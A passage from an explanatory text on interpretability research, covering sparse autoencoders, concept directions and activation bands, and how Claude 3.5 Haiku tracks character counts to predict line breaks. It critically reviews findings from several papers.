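Bricken and colleagues also show that a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. A model with a single on-off unit might be trained on four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours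 the unit that mixes two contexts.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder, the method Gorton used on the curve units, tries to undo the mixing by rewriting a layer's activation vector x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. The autoencoder computes that activation as an ordinary ReLU unit would, with its own weight vector wᵢ and bias cᵢ:

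fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the squared distance between x and the sum, plus a penalty of λ times the total of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given input, because without it the autoencoder could use a little of every feature.

The penalty also changes the sizes of the activations that remain. If a single feature is present with strength a, the loss from recording it as f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best value for a feature of strength 3 is 2.5, and the best value for one of strength 0.4 is zero. So a feature's activation tends to be lower than its strength, and a weakly present feature can be recorded as zero. The language model never computes these activations, which are part of the researcher's description of a layer.

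Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-unit layer of a language model with one layer of attention, and focused on a version with 4,096 features. One team member then rated how interpretable features and units were, without knowing which was which, using samples from the whole range of activation. A rating above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for units, which meant that he could not even guess what a typical unit responded to. Sampling the whole range matters because many polysemantic units seem to respond to one thing when a researcher checks only their strongest activations.

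### A feature for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 features responds to text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. Arabic script is convenient for testing because a computer can recognise it from the characters alone. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This share rose with the size of the activation, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

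A weak activation is substantial evidence of Arabic, even though only 25% of weak activations fall on Arabic tokens. That share is low mostly because Arabic is rare. Other tokens outnumber Arabic ones by about 768 to 1, so for the share to reach 25%, a weak activation must be about 256 times as likely on an Arabic token as on any other. An activation above 5 must be nearly 38,000 times as likely.

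Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature at a slight angle to the direction the model uses would behave inconsistently at low activations. Suppose an Arabic script feature has a cosine of 0.9 with the model's Arabic direction and 0.3 with some unrelated direction. Ignoring the bias, Arabic with strength 6 gives an activation of 5.4, while the unrelated property with strength 2 gives 0.6. Strong activations would then come almost entirely from Arabic, and weak ones from a mixture. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the weak activations of curve unit 3b:379 came mostly from flawed curves. A token can't be a flawed example of Arabic script in the same way, so it is hard to interpret the Arabic feature's activation as a degree of Arabicness.

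An activation of zero doesn't always mean that Arabic is absent either. The main Arabic feature was often inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where another Arabic feature was active. When the model split a character into two tokens, the main feature was usually active only on the second. Because several features represent Arabic, the size of any one feature's activation depends on how the autoencoder divided the concept among them.

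The model's predictions depend on how active this feature is. When the team subtracted the feature from the layer's activations throughout a text, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that followed, and the drop was larger where the feature had been more active. This is expected in this model, because only a weighted sum and a rescaling come between the layer and the scores for the next token. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument that larger activations have larger effects in models with many layers.

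### Concept directions and their strongest tokens

An autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can instead use labelled examples to compute a concept direction, a vector v in a layer's activation space. Two common choices for v are the average activation vector of the examples and the weight vector of a simple classifier trained to separate the examples from other tokens. A token with activation vector z gets the score z·v, a dot product, which is a degree of match with v in the plainest sense.

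In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how well such scores separate tokens that belong to a concept from tokens that don't. They mostly used a version of Meta's Llama model that takes both images and text, in which a token can be a small patch of an image. For photographs with labelled surfaces, they set a threshold that only 2% of tokens outside a concept exceed, then measured the share of tokens inside the concept that exceed it. That share grew from layer to layer and levelled off in the middle of the model. It peaked at only about 40%, so most tokens inside a concept scored in the same range as 98% of the tokens outside it.

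Part of this overlap may come from the labels. When a passage is labeled "joy", the label covers every word in it, including words that express no joy by themselves. A joy direction shouldn't give every word in the passage a high score.

Most tokens fell below that level, but most images containing a concept had at least one token above it. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the directions for "animal" and "person" both gave fairly high scores to the dog, but only "animal" had any extremely high scores.

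The team turned this into a detector that reports a concept if any token's score exceeds a threshold. They compared it with averaging the scores of all tokens, scoring the model's summary vector for the whole input, and asking the model whether the concept was present. They measured performance by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a detector needs high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

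| Collection | Average of all tokens | Summary vector | Asking the model | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

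The strongest token gave the best result every time. The team then varied the threshold. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded it. They concluded that only these highest activations are reliable evidence and that lower ones mostly add noise.

The practical advice seems sound, but the conclusion about lower activations doesn't follow from it. A detector that flags a text whenever one token exceeds a threshold can raise a false alarm at any token. If each token in a 100-token text without the concept independently has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 87%. To reduce false alarms to 5% of such texts, the threshold must be high enough that only about one token in 2,000 exceeds it. Real tokens aren't independent, but the detector still needs an extreme threshold, even if moderate scores are informative.

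Averaging has the opposite weakness, because five relevant tokens barely change an average over 100 tokens. A fairer test of the weaker activations would convert each score into the evidence it provides and add up the results. Until someone compares that method with the strongest-token rule, the results show only that the strongest activation is the most useful single one, and the others may still be useful.

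The pattern did not hold for concept directions from sparse autoencoders, where detection was about equally good at every threshold the team tried. The team suggests that the autoencoder's training has already removed most of the weak activations, which would fit the effect of the penalty.

### How attention widens the gaps at the top

Goldberg and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why a few tokens score so far above the others. A layer of attention has several heads, each computing its own queries, keys and mixtures. They consider a head aligned with one concept, which compares tokens only by their scores along v and adds its result back along v.

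Let s₁, s₂, … be the tokens' current scores. For token i, the head gives token j the share

αᵢⱼ = e^(γsᵢsⱼ) / (e^(γsᵢs₁) + e^(γsᵢs₂) + …)

and the new score of token i is

sᵢ + λ(αᵢ₁s₁ + αᵢ₂s₂ + …),

where the positive constants γ and λ set how strongly the head compares tokens and how much it adds. A token with a score of zero gives equal shares to everything, so it takes in the plain average. A token with a high score gives larger shares to other tokens with high scores, so it takes in a larger average. It started higher and it also gains more, which widens the gap.

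For example, take ten tokens, eight with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Applying the same head three times gives these scores:

| Times applied | Eight background tokens | Middle token | Top token | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.57 | 2.97 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 3.21 | 5.48 | 2.09 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 4.72 | 8.59 | 10.95 | 3.87 | 2.35 |

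The two gaps start out equal, and after one application the upper gap is larger. In general, as a token's own score s rises, the average it takes in rises at a rate of γ times the variance of the scores, weighted by that token's shares. This variance is positive whenever the scores differ, so the gaps grow. The rate rises with s if the weighted scores are skewed upwards, meaning a few lie far above the average while most lie slightly below it. Rare concepts produce this skew, so upper gaps grow faster than lower ones.

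By the third application the effect has reversed. Nearly all of both higher tokens' shares now go to the top token, so the two gain almost the same amount, 5.39 and 5.47. The gap between them hardly grows, so they become more alike relative to their size. Goldberg and colleagues prove that this levelling eventually becomes the dominant effect, but argue that real models don't reach that point because they have too few layers and too much else happens in each one.

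They found heads with the required alignment for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling these heads narrowed the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the gap, but the theory doesn't explain where the first differences between tokens come from. Nothing in the theory favours correct scores either, since a token that scores highly by mistake gets the same boost.

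If this account is right, a token's score depends partly on the other tokens in the text. Without the top token, the middle token in the example would move from 1 to 1.17 in the first application instead of 1.57. Likewise, the same word would get a higher joy score in a text that has a more joyful word elsewhere. This may well be useful to the model, but it means that a score twice as high doesn't necessarily indicate a match twice as good.

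### Bands of activation on a single coordinate

Other work suggests that a concept can correspond to values in the middle of an activation's range instead of at the top. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations from four language models while the models processed labelled texts, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. The team uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the hidden state, the vector that a layer passes on to the next. Such a coordinate need not have its own ReLU and can be negative.

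For a given coordinate and category, the activations across texts roughly followed a bell curve. The curves for different categories had different centres, and they often overlapped little on the coordinates that mattered most for a category. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each category a band from 2.5 standard deviations below its average activation to 2.5 above.

Two coordinates in Llama illustrate the idea. Stories near the middle of coordinate 1525's range were about core technology, such as microprocessors. Those near the lower end mixed science with sports or world affairs, such as a story about genetically altered racers that could run for hours. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as stories about subscription plans and a stock exchange. Coordinate 2587 had business stories in the middle, stories with elements of world affairs or sports below them,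 and stories about software and chip companies above. Naming these coordinates after their strongest activations would wrongly label 1525 as business and 2587 as technology. However, the team showed only three stories at each level, which is too few to measure the pattern.

To test whether the bands matter, they tried to make a model fail on one category without affecting its accuracy on the others. They took the 30–50% of coordinates with the highest activations for the target category. In one condition, they set these coordinates to zero for every text. In the other, they set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell inside the target category's band. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

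| Model and texts | Target, whole coordinate | Others, whole coordinate | Target, band only | Others, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Editing only the band lowered accuracy on the target category about as much as editing the whole coordinate, and lowered accuracy on the other categories by up to 25 percentage points less. The largest difference was for Llama on encyclopedia articles, where accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66 points. The method worked better on GPT-2, whose accuracy on the other encyclopedia categories was almost unaffected. Confining the edits to a band also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict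 text.

However, one would expect this saving even if the network made no use of bands. A band edit changes only values inside the band, so it changes fewer values in the other categories, and how many fewer depends only on where the values lie. Suppose another category has the same spread as the target. If its average is one standard deviation from the target's, 93% of its values fall inside the target's band. At three standard deviations 31% do, and at five fewer than 1% do.

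Ordinary concept directions would also produce different averages. If business stories move the hidden state in some direction, every coordinate with a nonzero entry in that direction gets a different average for business stories. Suppose that world affairs adds nothing to a coordinate, business adds 3, and technology adds 6 through a different direction. The coordinate then has three bands, with business in the middle, even though each category is just a direction.

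Individual coordinates may also be a poor place to look. Suppose two categories differ by half a standard deviation on each of 100 coordinates, which otherwise vary independently. The two bell curves mostly overlap on any one coordinate, but along the direction that combines all 100, their averages are five standard deviations apart and they barely overlap.

A band matters in itself only if some later part of the network responds to middle values and not to higher ones. Three ReLU units can together produce such a peak, but the edits don't show that these models contain that combination. A useful comparison would be an edit that removes the target's direction and leaves everything else in place. If that edit affected the other categories as little as the band edit does, the results could be explained without bands.

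### The end of a scale or the middle of one

In Goldberg's results, the strongest activations are the best evidence for a concept, while the clearest examples on Haider's two coordinates have mid-range values. These findings are compatible because the teams measured along different directions. Goldberg's team chose each direction so that the concept would score high on it. Haider's team used the model's existing coordinates, and nothing in training requires a concept's examples to have the highest or lowest values on a coordinate.

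Both results occur in a two-dimensional example with world affairs at (0, 0), business at (3, 4) and technology at (6, 0). On the first coordinate, business lies between the other two, so its clearest examples have intermediate activations. Business is highest on the second coordinate, and a classifier trained to find business stories would choose a direction close to that coordinate's axis.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves when such a direction exists. It treats a concept as a set of inputs and examines whether one ReLU feature can be active on exactly those inputs. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes. A single feature can separate a finite set of examples from the others exactly when the two convex hulls don't touch. In the example, the point for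 business is not on the line segment joining the other two, so a direction exists. On the first coordinate alone, the hull of the other two runs from 0 to 6 and includes business at 3, so no single threshold can separate business from them.

If other concepts surround a concept on all sides, it is not the most extreme in any direction. Several features together can still separate it by each excluding the examples on one side, provided that no other examples fall inside its convex hull. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on artificial clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster on the outside, one ReLU feature was enough for a perfect F1 score. For a surrounded cluster, the best single feature in one autoencoder scored only 0.41, while requiring seven features to be active together gave 0.89. Each of the seven is active over a large region, and its largest activations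 may be far from the cluster.

A researcher needs some reason to think that a concept lies at the end of a direction before treating the strongest activations along it as the clearest examples. Training a classifier on labels provides such a reason, but picking a coordinate because it is often large for a category does not.

### Matching features to labels without their sizes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that the size of activations did not help match features to concepts, as one would expect it to if size were a good measure of how well an input matches a concept. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors that two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, produce for whole photographs, then matched features to human labels, such as "has a striped breast" for birds or "umbrella" for everyday scenes.

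Their method sets every activation above zero to 1 and all others to 0. It picks the feature that agrees best with the label, sets aside the photographs that feature accounts for, and repeats the search on the rest, choosing up to three features in all. The alternative, a standard method, works in similar steps but uses the full activations.

To check the matches, the team used an image generator to change one thing in each photograph, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing a car from a street. They kept about 2,900 pairs of bird photographs and 2,500 pairs of everyday scenes. If a match was right, its features should switch on when the edit adds the attribute and off when it removes it. For nearly every autoencoder, features matched without regard to activation size passed this test more often than features matched using full activations. On the original labels,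 full activations were sometimes competitive for everyday scenes, but for birds they did hardly better than with an untrained autoencoder.

Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which record only whether an attribute is present. Such labels can penalise a graded feature. Suppose three birds have stripes and a fourth doesn't, so the label is (1, 1, 1, 0). One feature has activations (1, 1, 10, 0), perhaps because the third bird has much bolder stripes. Another has activations (1, 1, 1, 1), so it wrongly includes the plain bird. The cosine with the label is 0.69 for the first feature and 0.87 for the second, so a method based on cosines picks the second. If every nonzero activation is set to 1, the first feature becomes (1, 1, 1, 0) and matches the label perfectly.

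The test with edited photographs has the same bias, because it too counts only whether features switch on or off, and the edits add or remove an attribute without varying how much of it there is. A feature that tracked the boldness of stripes would score no higher for doing so. The team also deliberately penalised features whose activation size distinguishes several concepts, as Haider's bands would, because they regard this as a failure to separate the concepts. Their result is a good reason to ignore size when checking whether an attribute is present, but it gives little information about what size represents.

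Ignoring size also causes a problem with many newer autoencoders, which keep only the largest activations for each input (32 in most of these experiments) and set the rest to zero. A feature can then be inactive because other features had larger activations, rather than because the input matched it poorly. Zhang and colleagues report that in one such autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2, a feature for words with an "s" near the start missed 682 tokens beginning with "s". Its score was usually positive for those tokens, but other features scored higher.

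### Confidence and intensity

An activation could be large because the input strongly supports the conclusion that a concept is present, which is confidence, or because a lot of the concept is present, which is intensity. "I was slightly annoyed" leaves no doubt that the speaker was annoyed, but the annoyance is mild. "Well, that was quite a performance" might express fury, admiration or neither. A measure of confidence should be higher for the first sentence, while a measure of intensity might be higher for the second if the speaker was furious. Only confidence applies to Arabic script, because being Arabic script isn't a matter of degree.

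The way a researcher finds a direction affects whether it is likely to measure confidence or intensity. Suppose a researcher uses logistic regression to train a classifier on sentences labeled "angry" or "not angry". The classifier's weighted sum estimates log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the label is "angry". The sum is designed to measure confidence, so 2.2 corresponds to a probability of 90% and 4.6 to 99%. A mildly but unmistakably angry complaint should therefore score as high as a furious one. In practice, the furious one may score higher because it is likely to contain more words that suggest anger, so confidence and intensity rise together.

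A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a layer's activations without using labels, so the size of a feature's activation reflects how much of the feature's direction the layer contains. Length along that direction may represent intensity or confidence in the language model, and the feature's activation will follow whichever it represents. A single number can't separate the two, just as one neuron's firing rate can't separate the width of a grating's stripes from their contrast.

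Star ratings come closer to testing intensity than labels that only mark presence. Zhang and colleagues used sentences from Yelp reviews rated one to five stars. One-star sentences were the easiest for a simple linear classifier to tell from all the others, and four-star sentences were the hardest. This is what one would expect if approval varied by degree along a single direction. One star would be at an end, where one threshold can isolate it, while four stars would be between three and five.

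But the experiment treated the ratings as five unrelated labels and didn't test whether they fall in order along any direction. There are also simpler explanations. Angry customers may use more distinctive words, and if each sentence takes its rating from the whole review, many sentences in four-star reviews will be neutral or indistinguishable from those in five-star ones.

A direct test would vary the intensity of an emotion separately from how clearly the text expresses it. "I am slightly annoyed", "I am annoyed" and "I am furious" differ in intensity but leave little doubt about the emotion. A second set of sentences could keep the emotion mild and vary how clearly they express it. An activation that rises across the first set and stays level across the second would measure intensity, and the reverse pattern would indicate confidence that the emotion is present. If activation along one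 direction stayed level as intensity rose, the model might still represent intensity, because a network can divide a graded quantity among several features along a curved manifold, with each feature most active over part of the range.

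## How a language model counts characters in a line

A curved manifold is easiest to study when a program can measure the quantity that varies along it, such as the number of characters in a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, tracks this number and uses it to predict where a line should end. Unlike InceptionV1's curve units, Haiku compares two quantities at one step of this process, although it stores neither in advance.

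### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued that some features need at least two dimensions, whereas researchers had mostly assumed that a language model represents each feature as a single direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle don't, because each limits the other. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

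Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group accounted for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. To test whether models use these circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. When the team moved the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activations with their average, the answers shifted towards the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the token's activations with those for the new day. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle in a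 model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that researchers had been using "linear" for two separate claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features combine by addition and grow longer as they become more intense, which can also be true of a circular feature. Its angle gives the value, such as the day of the week, and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. Each angle defines a ray that behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so the circle amounts to a continuous collection of them. Olah suggested that treating the circle as one feature would be more natural if the points between days meant something, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday.

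Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" moved Monday's position towards Tuesday and "very early" moved it towards Sunday. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that such shifts mean little. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

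Gupta and colleagues concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation usually stayed near one day's angle but moved 21–27% closer to the centre, so distance from the centre seems to reflect confidence in this case. They tested only weekdays, which are already discrete, and acknowledge that a continuous quantity might behave differently.

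### Fitting the next word into the line

Character count is closer to a continuous quantity. Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break lines at a fixed width, so a model trained to predict the next token has to learn when that token will be a newline. A person can see how much room is left on the line, but the model receives only a number identifying each token, which doesn't indicate how many characters the token has.

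In one of the team's examples, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so it fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the length of the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

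To study this, the team removed the newlines from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### Ten features on one curve

The team used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million features. They found ten features whose average activation varied smoothly with the number of characters since the last newline. Each has a hill-shaped tuning curve, like the ones that InceptionV1's curve units have for orientation. On the word "called" in the aluminum example, one active feature covers about 35 to 55 characters and another about 45 to 65. The curves get wider at higher counts, so the features distinguish long lines less finely than short ones.

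The other description starts from the layer's activations. The team averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found the principal components of these averages, which are the perpendicular directions along which they varied most. The first six accounted for 95% of the variance. The averages form a single twisting curve in these six dimensions, and it looks like a helix, or coiled spring, in the first three. Each count is a position along the curve, and the ten features cover overlapping stretches of it.

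A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two descriptions are compatible. Each count is a point on a circle of radius 1, and each additional character moves the point 3 degrees. Feature A has the direction for a count of 40, feature B has the direction for 60, and each feature's activation is ReLU(dot product − 0.5).

| Characters so far | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.47 | 0 |
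| 40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 55 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.50 |

An activation of 0.47 for feature A could mean either 35 or 45 characters. Feature B distinguishes the two, because it is active at 45 but not at 35. Between 40 and 60, the two activations together identify the count exactly. In Haiku, most counts activate two or three features. Adding up the ten features' directions, each weighted by its activation, closely reproduces the whole curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

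The hill appears because the activation vector turns away from the feature's direction as the count passes the best value. The feature still responds more strongly to a longer vector, as a simple cell does to a bar of higher contrast. If the vector for 40 characters doubles in length, feature A's activation rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish features that each cover a stretch of the curve, as here, from a compact group of features that together span the whole curve. The stretches in Haiku don't seem arbitrary, since crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. Some features also depend on the line's width. Of three features that cover about 20 to 45 characters, one is active at all widths, another responds more strongly to long lines, and the third responds more strongly to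 lines that are nearly full.

The model represents the count along a curve through six dimensions. A weighted sum of the activations still predicts the count very well, with an R² (the share of the variation it explains) of 0.985, just as a weighted sum of coordinates can give a point's height on a helix. On a straight line, 150 well-separated counts would need vectors of very different lengths, and the model rescales vectors before each layer uses them, which removes much of that difference. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this problem, but it would take 150 dimensions and make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 142.

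Representing the counts on a curve in six dimensions is a compromise. As a side effect, the cosine between two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts move apart. The team calls this ringing. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which near neighbours attracted each other and all other points repelled each other. A simple detector for one count can therefore respond slightly more to a distant count than to a closer one, so its output isn't a reliable measure of closeness over the whole range.

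### Building the count from token lengths

Several attention heads in the model's first two layers build the curve from token lengths. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends almost entirely to the previous newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the share that remains on the newline is a rough measure of how many tokens the line has so far.

A head might give all its attention to the newline for the first 4 tokens and none after token 14. At an average of about 4 characters per token, it contributes an estimate of 16 characters at the start and 56 later, adjusted up if the recent tokens are longer than average and down if they are shorter. Other heads switch at other points in the line. In the first of these layers, each head's output moves along nearly a straight line, and the sum of the outputs curves because the heads move at different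 points in the line. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. A classifier trained to pick the exact count from the activations was still typically off by about 5 characters.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens have a similar set of features for the width of the line they end. To compute how much room is left, the model has to compare this width with the current count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this, which they call boundary heads. Each head computes its query from the current token, which carries the count, and its key from an earlier newline, which carries the width.

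In the layer's activations, the directions for a count and a width are not very similar, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. The head's query and key weights rotate the two curves into alignment, which brings the highest cosine close to 1. The best match is between a count and a slightly larger width, so the head gives the newline the most attention when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

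The simplified circle shows why rotation is useful. Suppose widths are placed on it in the same way as counts, and a head rotates the count forward by 15 degrees, the angle for five characters. For a count i and a width k, the score is then cos(3° × (k − i − 5)). It reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, as at 45 characters in a 50-character line or 95 in a 100-character line. At 45 characters in a 100-character line, it is −0.87. If the model instead stored the count and width as lengths along a single direction, a dot product would multiply them. The score would be 2,250 at 45 characters in a 50-character line and 4,500 at 45 in a 100-character line, so it would be higher for the line with much more room left.

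The output of one such head is ambiguous. In the example, the score is the same for 2 characters left as for 8. One of Haiku's boundary heads likewise produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset, so that one head's output changes where another's hardly does. Their summed outputs represent the remaining space as a position on a new curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance.

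The model gets both the count and the width from the input text, so it compares them without a stored template. The head's weights fix only how far it rotates one relative to the other, so a single head can work for any width.

In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, these two quantities vary along almost perpendicular directions, and the model adds them into the same vector. If they shared one direction, 8 characters left and a word that needs 9 would give the same total as 9 left and a word that needs 8, although only the second word fits. Because the directions are almost perpendicular, the two cases are different points, and a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

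A unit could then compute ReLU(length needed − space left). For "aluminum" this is 9 − 8 = 1, and for "tin" it is 4 − 8 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero. Haiku has features that behave roughly like this, activating only when the next word would make the line too long, and others that activate when the word barely fits. Using a boundary drawn from the average activations, the team separated real tokens that precede a newline from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen token that precedes a newline scores higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. The misses are partly due to the model's uncertainty about the next word. The team also believes the full mechanism is more complicated, since many words consist of several tokens.

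### Changing the count and misplacing the start of a line

If the curve represents the count that the model uses, altering it should alter where the model breaks lines. When the team set the curve's dimensions to zero in one early layer, the predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. In the aluminum example, they also replaced, in three neighbouring layers, the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a newline. Altering the two-dimensional estimate of the remaining space also changed the prediction.

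These results show that later layers use how strongly the features respond. The mere fact that some count feature is active would be useless, because at least one is active at nearly every point in a line. The model does use a threshold to make the final choice between a word and a newline, but only after it has combined the graded quantities.

The team also looked for text that would disrupt the count. Some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, so it makes sense to count from it there. The team inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line's length. The heads then divided their attention between "@@" and the newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break, which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

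The researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most moderately lowered the newline's probability but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly sequences common in code such as ">>" and "}}", had a much larger effect. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used the mechanism to find a failure that the model's normal behaviour would not have revealed. However, the correlation is imperfect, and characters from code could also affect the prediction by making the passage look less like prose.

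The team calls these failures "visual illusions", after drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. They say that in both cases a normally helpful cue can distort an estimate of length, but they don't claim a direct analogy with human vision.

The researchers' comparison with place cells is somewhat stronger. Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place, so different cells fire along different stretches of a narrow track. The count features likewise cover overlapping stretches of a line, and these stretches get wider as the count rises, much as brains represent larger numbers less precisely. The researchers also compare the features for remaining space with boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. These similarities are in how a group of detectors divides up a range. The researchers call the analogies imperfect,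 and the study gives no evidence that Haiku learns or computes its count the way an animal learns its position. Place cells are also physical parts of the brain, while the ten features come from a crosscoder that the researchers trained to describe Haiku.

### Attempts to find the count in open models

Only Anthropic can examine Haiku's activations, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in models whose weights are public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often models predicted the newlines correctly. It then found the layer where a weighted sum of the activations best predicts the character count.

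| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | R² for the count | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have a smooth curve ordered by count, and in Llama and Gemma individual autoencoder features have hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. But the count curve mostly fits into three dimensions instead of six, and the count is clearest several layers later than in Haiku. The largest GPT-2 does far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size isn't the most important factor. T-Tech suggests that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more. A readable count doesn't guarantee accurate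 newline prediction either, since the two Pythia models have almost equally readable counts but one predicts newlines correctly nearly twice as often as the other.

These measurements are correlational, and T-Tech did not look for boundary heads. The experiment also used a single line width, so it can't show whether the model represents the number of characters so far or the number remaining. If every line is about 150 characters wide, one number determines the other, so a weighted sum that predicts one also predicts the other.

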